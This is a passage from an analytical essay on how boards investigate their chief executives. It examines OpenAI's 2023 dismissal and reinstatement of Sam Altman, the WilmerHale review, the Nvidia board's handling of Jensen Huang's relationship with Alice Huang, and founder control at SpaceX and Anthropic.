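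The directors had more reason to check Sutskever's claims because he wanted them to dismiss Altman. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam." At the trial he said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time," according to a report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

### What the memos alleged

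Sutskever began the memo on Altman by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying," undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He alleged, for example, that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, and had subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him feedback.

One section, which closely resembles the failed-test case, accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought about sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to the DSB, an internal safety board. At the trial, Musk's lawyers went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

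Sutskever had not checked this allegation with Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. He had believed what Murati told him. He also wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, and Sutskever did not ask that executive about it.

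In his memo, he suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had spoken to any of them. When asked why he had not approached them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He now thinks secondhand knowledge is useful mainly as "an invitation for further investigation."

The directors also had their own experiences to draw on. Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026). McCauley described concerns about lies, Altman's resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

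In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to *Pattern Of Lying*, NDTV's summary of the article, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, but Toner found that the panel had never approved the most controversial ones. If that account is right, this allegation was much better supported than the one about GPT-4 Turbo, because a director had checked Altman's statement.

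Altman denies having been dishonest. According to California Insider, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," DW reported. But in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow recounts that Altman blamed a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, which he acknowledged had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career.

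### The dismissal

When the board announced Altman's dismissal, it cited a "deliberative review process" and said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. But the directors had only the memos, their own experiences and some weeks of private discussion. They had not conducted a full inquiry or asked Altman to respond.

Sutskever, who had made the complaint, also voted on it. The board had six members, so the three independent directors were one short of a majority and probably needed his vote.

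Altman had a chance to respond only after the decision. In a tense call, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall this. The remark could be an admission or just exasperation, and an investigator would have asked him which he meant.

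The directors lost control within days. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders that weekend, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and later testified that he did so to try to save the company.

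### The WilmerHale review

The directors who had dismissed Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of their departure, according to Farrow. Under the settlement, D'Angelo stayed on the board and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review as a special committee. They interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to a statement by Taylor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

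The firm started work on December 8, 2023. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. Sutskever was one of the people it interviewed. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The old board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons.
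- The decision did not stem from worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
- The old board believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect to destabilize the company.
- It acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to address its concerns.
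- It "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal."

The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced that the directors had unanimously concluded that the two were the right leaders for OpenAI, and Altman rejoined the board.

### What "did not mandate removal" settles

The phrase means that, in WilmerHale's view, nothing Altman had done obliged the board to dismiss him. The firm also found that the board was entitled to dismiss him, so the phrase doesn't mean that the dismissal was wrong. It also doesn't establish whether he lied.

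Suppose investigators in the failed-test case find that the chief executive knowingly gave the board a false result. They could still write that this conduct "did not mandate removal," because the directors might reasonably choose a warning or a pay cut instead. They could write the same words about a chief executive who had told the truth. The phrase would be more informative if OpenAI had explained what conduct would have mandated removal. Very little forces a board to dismiss its chief executive, so most misconduct would probably not mandate removal.

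Many readers took the finding as an acquittal. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired," which is accurate only with the qualification about firing. Fortune (2024) said the summary dispelled speculation that he had done something nefarious, but noted that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

The finding about safety also concerns only the old board's motives, not whether Altman followed the safety rules. Directors can dismiss someone for lying about a safety review even if they think the model is harmless. David Schizer, a former law school dean and paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, made a similar point at the trial. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that none was required, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out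 to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

The published list of matters that did not cause the dismissal also omits Altman's statements to the board, which were the old directors' main complaint. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors dismissed Altman for the reason they had stated, which was that they thought he was not candid with them. OpenAI has never published a finding on whether they were right.

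Taylor and Summers later wrote, in a public reply to criticism from Toner, that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman, and that they had found him "highly forthcoming." Their description is some evidence of how he treated the new directors, but much weaker evidence of how he had treated the old ones. He also had an obvious reason to be open with the people reviewing his case.

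### A review without a written report

Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings and never wrote a report. Farrow told The Verge that many legal experts found this extraordinary, and he contrasted it with the long published reports on the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed.

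People also disagree about who heard the briefings. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received them. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie." Farrow said Altman might have been misinformed. With a written report, the company could have settled the question by checking who received a copy.

According to thezvi, some directors told The New Yorker that continuing doubts about the review could lead to "a need for another investigation." A second investigation would be harder than the first because memories have faded and both Sutskever and Murati have left the company.

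### Six tests of independence

The table applies the six tests of an investigator's independence to the WilmerHale review.

| Test | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Two new directors chose the firm, but Altman had proposed both of them for the board | Doubtful |
| Payment and dismissal | The special committee hired the firm and says it gave the firm enough resources and authority | Probably passed |
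| Scope | The firm could look into issues it found for itself, but accounts of its focus conflict | Unclear |
| Evidence | Extensive documents and interviews, but many witnesses worked for Altman | Partly passed |
| Past or hoped-for business | OpenAI's summary lists no ties between the firm and the company or its leaders | Unknown |
| Recipient of the findings | The special committee received them directly, but only orally | Passed, with a poor record |

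The most serious concern is how the investigators were chosen. During the crisis, Altman messaged Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with "me as CEO and then Bret handles the investigation." Altman therefore suggested who should investigate the complaints against him, and got the people he suggested.

Altman could not appoint the new directors alone, because the old directors still controlled the board and had to accept the settlement. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his approval of the new directors deserves a little less weight than his criticism of Altman.

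Two of the accused in the *Oracle* case had also helped recruit their investigators. Taylor and Summers could have eased such doubts by publishing a list of their ties to Altman and describing his part in selecting them.

Accounts of the review's scope differ, which makes it harder to assess. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale examined the management and governance issues brought to the old board and others the firm identified itself. thezvi, drawing on The New Yorker, describes a much narrower inquiry that focused on possible crimes and was meant to find a way to acquit Altman. Both accounts could be partly true if the firm examined all the issues but the committee asked only whether any of them required Altman's dismissal. The committee could settle the question by publishing its instructions to the firm.

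Simon Gaugush, a lawyer who was not involved in the review, said in 2023 that it "feels more like a showpiece" meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He said this before the firm conducting the review had found anything, so his comment is an opinion about the incentives rather than evidence about the work.

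The six tests also do not cover timing. Altman was already back in charge when the investigation started. If the investigators had found against him, Taylor and Summers would have had to consider dismissing him again, weeks after executives had warned that the company could not survive without him. Both directors had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, and even directors with no ties to Altman would have been reluctant to reopen that deal.

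Altman's return also meant that anyone at OpenAI who spoke to WilmerHale worked for the man they were discussing. According to NDTV's summary of the New Yorker article, Altman told Murati during the crisis that his allies were "going all out" to dig up dirt on his opponents, including her. If so, she had good reason to be careful. OpenAI did not announce any interim measures to protect witnesses, such as having the special committee decide their pay and dismissal.

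### Was the process fair?

The old board dismissed Altman without telling him the allegations or giving him a chance to answer them. The WilmerHale review was almost certainly better in this respect. It included interviews with OpenAI executives and lasted three months, which left time to check what they said. OpenAI did not say whether the investigators put each allegation to Altman.

People with conflicts of interest took part in both decisions. In November, Sutskever helped judge accusations he had made himself. Toner may also have had a personal stake. She had published an article criticizing OpenAI in October 2023, and Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board. D'Angelo, who had requested the evidence and served on the board that dismissed Altman, was still a director when the board reached its unanimous conclusion in March. As a witness, he should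 normally have stepped aside. But his agreement gives that conclusion some weight, because he had more reason than Taylor or Summers to defend the original decision.

Neither board published a standard of proof. The old board did not need one to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusted, but it presented his lack of candor as the conclusion of a review, and that conclusion needs a standard. The new board's summary describes a loss of trust but does not address whether he lacked candor, the question that would need a standard.

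Murati and Sutskever also deserved a fair process. They had taken a considerable risk, and their colleagues could not learn from the published findings whether the two had been right, mistaken or malicious.

### Haste and secrecy

Sutskever testified that the old board rushed because its members were inexperienced in board matters. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that other witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice, while experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

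The best defense of the board's haste is that a slower process might never have finished. Any inquiry with dozens of interviews would have leaked. Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear, and Altman's quick return shows how much support he could call on.

The directors could have conducted a short investigation instead of either acting at once or spending three months on a review. Their own lawyers could have secretly preserved the messages and safety records that same week. Two or three interviews would have been enough to test the most important claims. Kwon could have told the directors what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo, and the safety board's records should have shown whether it had reviewed the model. The directors could then have given Altman the specific allegations and a day or two to answer, perhaps while on leave. He might still have rallied the staff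 against them, but they would have had something to show employees who wanted to know what he had done.

Secrecy is normal in corporate investigations. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that publicizing an internal investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest. A written report might have reached Musk's lawyers, and witnesses who spoke frankly may have expected privacy.

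The secrecy didn't protect the company for long. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about the dismissal. The allegations then came out through a lawsuit by Musk, a rival, whose lawyers chose many of the questions. Farrow points out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use Delaware law to demand the records behind the review. If Altman is innocent of the main charges, the secrecy hurt him too, since he was still defending his honesty in court in 2026.

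The new board's secrecy is harder to excuse than the old board's haste. The old directors were acting against a powerful executive and feared that he would find out, while the new ones had three months, a major law firm and no emergency. They could have published a sentence on each main allegation while keeping the full report private. For GPT-4 Turbo, they only needed to say whether the model had gone through the required review, whether Altman had misdescribed that requirement, and how sure the investigators were.

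However, the old board's mistakes limited what any later inquiry could achieve. The board dismissed Altman before testing the evidence, which turned a question about his conduct into a fight over OpenAI's survival that the new directors inherited.

### Would the same complaint travel differently now?

When OpenAI announced the findings, it also adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict of interest policy and created more board committees. It elected three more outside directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, now called the Integrity Line, for employees and contractors.

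An engineer with a complaint like Murati's could now report it anonymously through the hotline. This would have made little difference in 2023, because her complaint reached the independent directors easily without it, and her identity would have been easy to guess from the screenshots, which included her own messages and her review of Altman. Unless an unpublished rule sends such reports to the board, they still go first to compliance staff, who work for the chief executive.

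The GPT-4 Turbo allegation would probably get a better hearing today. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Zico Kolter testified that the board's Safety and Security Committee, which he chairs, had twice formally asked to delay a model. The committee could ask to see the safety review instead of relying on Altman's description of it. The other directors would decide whether he had lied about the review.

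*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reports that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. Directors who serve on both boards have to weigh what losing Altman would cost investors, even if they feel no loyalty to him.

Summers resigned from the board in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). If later directors never received the briefings, his departure may have left Taylor as the only board member who had heard WilmerHale's findings directly from the firm. A director who received a new complaint about Altman's candor would have no report to compare it with and would have to ask Taylor what he remembered.

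## The investigation of Jensen Huang at Nvidia

The inquiry into Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, began with press reports rather than any known employee complaint. The reports concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at an Nvidia customer, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The two Huangs are not related.

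The New York Times published the accusation, so the directors could learn of it without a hotline. They otherwise faced the same problems as with any complaint against a chief executive. The people who had asked Huang about his conduct and the staff who had checked the customer all worked for him. The directors had to find an investigator who did not, and decide whether Huang should run the company during the investigation.

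### From the first questions to the reinstatement

Alice Huang ran Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that has bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Under Investigation*. US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, and since 2024 US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get them.

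In October 2025 The New York Times published an article that drew attention to the two Huangs' public meetings. Reuters' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang misled top lawyer on affair with Alice Huang* (2026) reports that some of Nvidia's leaders discussed the relationship with Jensen Huang that autumn, and he told them it was appropriate. It also reports that when journalists asked again in October 2026, he told colleagues, including the general counsel, Tim Teter, that these were standard dealings with a customer. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and on messages from October 2026, but not on any from 2025. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that he has since testified that the sexual relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, which means it was under way when his colleagues first raised the subject.

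In late October 2026 the Times reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 5 Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives demanded that Jensen Huang brief Congress. On November 8 the board announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate with help from outside lawyers. Jensen Huang told staff the same day that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that he supported the inquiry. ABC Money's *Nvidia CEO investigation follows alleged China spy link* (2026) asks whether the board acted on its own initiative or only because political pressure forced it to. The board cited the press reports as its reason.

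On November 10 Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Huang resigned on November 12, the day Reuters reported that he had had a relationship with an Nvidia employee. The Times had reported one with a different employee earlier that week. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and a director, Harvey Jones, became chair of the board.

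On November 17 Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO," according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him as chief executive and director. The board said the inquiry would continue to its conclusion, and it was still open in early December, when Huang testified to House and Senate committees.

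### What Huang admits and denies

Huang admits the affair with Alice Huang and another with a senior Nvidia executive, and he testified that he did not volunteer his affairs to the board. He also admitted under oath that he had deliberately concealed the relationship with Alice Huang and misled the company, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO admits sexual relationship with Chinese businesswoman who sought senior post*. He made that admission to House committees in a closed session, so the public knows of it only secondhand.

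Jensen Huang denies the more serious allegations. He does not believe that Alice Huang was a Chinese agent or that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and he denies giving her sensitive information. He says Nvidia has complied with the law and has never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, though he accepts that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing rejects the spying allegation. The Justice Department has not publicly concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, and Nvidia's directors have not announced any findings.

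Two of Huang's reported answers are hard to reconcile. House members were skeptical of his claim that he had been unaware of concerns about Megaspeed evading export controls, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Two days later he told senators he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024," according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The lawmakers may have paraphrased his closed-door answer loosely. An investigator should compare the two transcripts.

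### The staff who checked Megaspeed

Nvidia's staff had examined Megaspeed before the scandal, with mixed results. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Huang testified that Teter had made this decision. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* recounts that Nvidia employees had visited a Megaspeed data center, where some of the staff did not want them to examine the computers.

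In public, Nvidia was more reassuring. A spokesman told The New York Times in October 2025 that visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence that chips had gone to China, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of the Times article. A year later, Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one." Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe* also quotes Nvidia's claims that an investigation had "debunked" the allegations and that Megaspeed was a typical regional cloud customer.

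Nvidia may have gained access after the refusal and then counted the chips, which would make the ban and the count consistent. But a count only shows where the chips were that day, not who was using them, and Chinese companies can also benefit from chips by using them over the internet. "Typical" is also an odd word for a customer Nvidia had banned 16 months earlier. The investigators should find out whether the ban was still in force and who approved that description.

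It is also unclear who was in charge of the compliance staff before November 2026. Huang told the House committees that Teter was, and Teter told them he wasn't, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that nobody was really in charge. Whoever supervised the team presumably reported to Huang, so the people checking Megaspeed worked indirectly for a man who was secretly involved with the woman who ran it.

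This does not show that the check was improper. The ban suggests the opposite, because it cut off Alice Huang's company during the affair, and Jensen Huang says he learned of it only later. But the ban is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the government had asked for the records a month earlier, which gave the staff a strong reason to be strict whatever their boss wanted.

The conflict also differs from the one in the failed-test case, where the security team would know that the complaint named its boss. Nvidia's compliance staff were checking a customer, and unless they knew about the affair, they had no reason to step aside. Teter told lawmakers he was taken aback when he learned of it. Huang was best placed to declare the conflict. He should have told an independent director about the relationship and recused himself from every decision about Megaspeed. The director could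 then have sent outside auditors to Megaspeed without telling the staff why.

An employee who doesn't know about such a conflict can still act in ways that further the conflicting interest. In late summer 2025 Singapore's police detained Alice Huang for questioning, and Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the US official who oversees chip export controls, to ask whether his agency had been involved. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a republished Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that in the following weeks the agency's staff had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval. The agency says it enforces the rules strictly by the book, and Nvidia says Teter did not know of the affair when he called.

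The investigators need to know whether Huang asked Teter to make the call, although a general counsel can have ordinary reasons to ask about a large customer's legal trouble. Teter is a witness on both the call and the ban, so neither he nor his department should investigate Huang. The directors avoided that problem by hiring Wachtell.

The directors also received a warning from outside the company. On June 1, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Teter and the chair of Nvidia's audit committee. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee has published, she questioned whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of export compliance. An outside review of the riskiest customers that summer would have given the directors something to rely on in November besides the work of Huang's subordinates.

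### Reassurance on the first day

In its November 8 statement, the board said it had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised." It added that it had confidence in Huang and his leadership team.

The sentence about security literally describes only what the directors knew. They had just opened the inquiry and did not announce their choice of law firm for another two days. The main evidence against Alice Huang was reportedly in a classified government memo, which the directors had probably not read. Having examined very little evidence, they would naturally have had little reason to believe that anything was wrong.

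The board did have reasons to reassure investors. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 13% since the Times story, and investors might have taken silence for bad news. The statement also rightly promised to examine "all available information." But the directors could have calmed investors by describing what they were doing, such as copying Huang's messages and checking his devices, without suggesting what they would find. Lawmakers later recounted that Huang had explained how he sometimes left phones and laptops with Alice Huang on trips abroad. That does not prove that anyone took secrets from them, but a board should look into facts like this before it offers reassurance.

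The board described the inquiry as a response to reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort." That description casts him as a possible victim and does not obviously cover whether he misled his colleagues or influenced decisions about Megaspeed, or whether his relationships with employees affected anyone's career. Wachtell may be examining all of these questions, but the directors should say whether it is.

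### A verdict on candor

On November 23, Nvidia announced that after discussions and meetings with Huang, the directors were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead NVIDIA."

Jensen Huang's candor was one of the main things in doubt. If Reuters is right, he gave misleading answers to questions about Alice Huang in both 2025 and 2026, and his colleagues apparently believed him. Talking to him again could show that his story had changed, but checking whether the new version was complete required comparing it with messages, travel records and other people's accounts, which was Wachtell's job. Nvidia's announcement does not mention any interim findings from the firm.

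The directors may have meant only that he had been open with them since resigning. That would be reasonable to say of a man who had admitted an affair, but it would not excuse his earlier answers. The directors also could not be sure that he had told them everything. On December 2 Teter told the House committees that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations at Nvidia, which he had not mentioned in his interview the day before. He may have told the directors about the request, or not thought of it when lawmakers questioned him, and Wachtell can check.

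*Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, collects the main criticisms. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps manage pension funds that hold about five million Nvidia shares, said the directors "have proven they're not independent." Nada Kakabadse, a professor of corporate governance, said the board had reached its verdict before it had the evidence. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School saw no sign that the board had won the support of its largest shareholders.

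The board defends Huang's return mainly on business grounds. Jones said that Huang was the right person to lead Nvidia and that his return was in the interest of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The shares rose 31.5% that day. Huang later told senators that the company had no designated heir, so the directors may well have feared a long search for a successor nobody had prepared. The directors can still dismiss him if the inquiry goes badly.

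These are serious reasons to want Huang back, but they don't explain why the board had to vouch for his honesty. It could have said that it needed him to run the company and had reached no conclusion about his candor. The jump in the share price shows how much investors value Huang, but it isn't evidence about whether he told the truth.

Reinstating him also made the inquiry harder, as Altman's return did at OpenAI. The witnesses work for him again, including Kress, who ran the company in his absence and is still its finance chief. The announcement did not mention any interim measures to protect them. Since the vote was unanimous, the directors overseeing the inquiry presumably voted for reinstatement too. If Wachtell finds that Huang misled them, they will have to admit publicly that they were wrong about him. The new directors who oversaw OpenAI's review had no earlier decision about Altman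 to defend.

Kim and Wachtell may still be entirely independent of Huang. The independent directors hired them, and the firm may report everything it finds. But those directors could not easily prove their own independence. IBTimes UK, citing the news site Semafor, puts the average director's tenure at nearly 15 years. Until November, Nvidia was also one of two companies in the S&P 500 without a board chair, so a colleague who doubted Huang's answers in 2025 had no obvious director to raise those doubts with.

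### The government's part

The board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* reports that President Trump told CNBC he had spoken to the board and "convinced them."

According to Business Standard, Vice President JD Vance also intervened personally. Huang testified that Vance called to offer Nvidia's directors access to the administration, which was willing to give assurances about security. He said Trump had called twice to ask about his family, and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him.

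The directors were right to consult the government. Only officials could tell them what the intelligence agencies knew about Alice Huang, and reinstating Jensen Huang without asking would have been reckless. But the directors put too much weight on the answer. Trump wrote that the government had no reason to believe Jensen Huang's return posed a security risk, and that the Attorney General had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). Neither statement addresses whether he misled his colleagues, which could be a good reason to dismiss a chief executive even if it broke no law.

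The administration also has its own interests. It approves Nvidia's chip exports, and its Justice Department is investigating both Megaspeed and Nvidia, which the SEC is investigating too. Policymakers reportedly received the intelligence memo about Alice Huang in the spring, months before the scandal, and Jensen Huang says the government never told him of its suspicions. If secrets leaked, those officials would have to explain why they had not warned him. He also told House committees that the administration had sought a $25 million donation from him for a new White House ballroom. The board should have treated the administration's assurances as evidence from an interested party, though none of this shows that the assurances were false.

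Kakabadse warned that the board had relied on the government's judgment instead of its own and left Nvidia dependent on an endorsement that a later administration could withdraw. The endorsement also puts pressure on the inquiry, because if Wachtell finds that Huang compromised security, it will contradict both the President and its own client.

Trump separately urged Nvidia to continue a thorough investigation of its compliance with export controls. Since then, the administration has distanced itself somewhat from the decision. The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* reports that Trump backed Huang again on December 4 but said he had told Republicans to do what they wanted, and that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said "the buck stops with the board."

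### The new committee and the compliance officer

Nvidia has also changed who supervises its compliance staff. On November 17, while Huang was out of office, it created a permanent board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are the other members. The trade compliance and national security teams report directly to the committee, and were to report to Kress, as interim chief executive, for day-to-day work. The committee meets at least quarterly, partly in executive session, which normally means without managers present.

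This makes the staff who check customers less dependent on executives. An analyst who doubts a customer's story can now take the problem to directors, even if the chief executive likes that customer. But the announcement did not give the committee control over the analyst's pay or dismissal, and Huang has presumably taken over Kress's role in the arrangement. According to Semafor, none of Nvidia's directors has national security experience, so the committee will depend on its outside lawyers and advisers. The committee also could not have acted on the affair unless somebody had told it.

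The chief compliance officer is supposed to fill that last gap by overseeing compliance across the whole company, which could include personal conflicts of interest as well as exports. On November 23 Nvidia said the officer would report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. An employee who suspected that Huang was hiding a relationship could then have told someone who answered to independent directors.

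A week later Nvidia changed the plan so that the officer will report to both Huang and the board, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. The company did not respond when Reuters asked why. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, said that it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both, and that what matters is which of them can hire, fire and set pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, suggested that the role might give Huang more freedom by creating "the facade of monitoring where none really exists."

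Nvidia also announced a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security, who both report to Huang. Singh reports in *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* that the vice president's team will assess the security risks of Nvidia's customers. Huang's tie to Megaspeed compromised this kind of work.

| Measure | Conflict it addresses | Remaining weakness |
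|---|---|---|
| Inquiry by independent directors and Wachtell | Huang's subordinates would otherwise investigate him | The same board has already vouched for his candor |
| Committee on national security and export controls | Staff who check customers depend on the chief executive | No announced control over those employees' pay or dismissal |
| Chief compliance officer | Staff who hear of a chief executive's personal conflict work for that person | Reports to Huang as well as the board |
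| Security chief and head of intelligence | None, though they may help to stop spies and smugglers | Both report to Huang while he is under investigation |

The security chief is the most urgent problem, because that person's staff may hold the records of Huang's devices and travel. Until the inquiry ends, the staff should take instructions on those records only from the directors' committee. Nvidia could also return to its original plan for the compliance officer, or at least give the board sole power to appoint, pay and dismiss that person.

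Neither change would reveal a close personal relationship between the chief executive and an employee or someone at a customer. Nvidia needs a rule that the chief executive must tell an independent director about any such relationship and stay out of decisions that affect the other person. An executive can still lie, but a false answer to a direct question is much easier to prove and punish than a failure to volunteer something.

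Observers disagree about whether the board will keep Huang. Busenbark thinks it will most likely dismiss him, even though that would mean repudiating its decision to bring him back within weeks of making it. Bill Birmingham, head of research at the investment firm Rex Financial, expects the directors to wait at least for the findings of their inquiry. Semafor reports that the directors have discussed expanding the board or replacing some members, though Nvidia has not confirmed any changes. If new directors join before Wachtell finishes, they should receive its report and lead the decision on it, since they will not have voted to bring Huang back.

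## When the board cannot or will not act

Suppose the inquiry in the failed-test case proves the complaint. The outside investigator finds a message in which the chief executive wrote, "We failed, but I'll tell the board we passed," and the independent directors vote to dismiss the chief executive. But the chief executive founded the company and holds 60% of the votes that elect the board. Within a week, the founder replaces the directors, and the new ones reinstate the founder and keep the report secret.

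The old directors could investigate, but they could remove the founder only while the founder let them stay. They could also publish a summary of their findings, and should have done so before the shareholder vote. The summary would have let employees, customers and regulators decide whether to trust the founder, and a shareholder vote could not have retracted it.

The power to investigate an executive and the power to remove one often belong to different people. A regulator may be able to demand a company's messages but not to dismiss anyone. A majority shareholder may be able to force out a chief executive without having read those messages.

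A director of a listed company can make a dispute with it public by resigning. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, SEC rules require the company to announce the resignation and file any letter the director sent it about the resignation. The director would have to keep trade secrets and legal advice out of the letter, but could probably write that the chief executive gave the board a false test result. Private companies generally don't have to disclose these resignations or letters.

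### Who can remove the leaders of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX, which owns xAI, than the founder in this example. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters that under the company's filing to sell shares, only holders of its Class B stock can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Musk controls these shares, which carry ten votes each. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* puts his share of the votes at 83.8%, though he owns less than half the equity. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard called the removal clause "not common", because boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive.

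SpaceX's independent directors could still investigate a complaint against Musk, since the federal rules on audit committees also apply to founder-controlled companies. If they proved the complaint, they could publish their findings and ask him to leave, but he could refuse and then replace them.

At Anthropic, no single founder has that much power. Its seven co-founders share 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC, and any four of them decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

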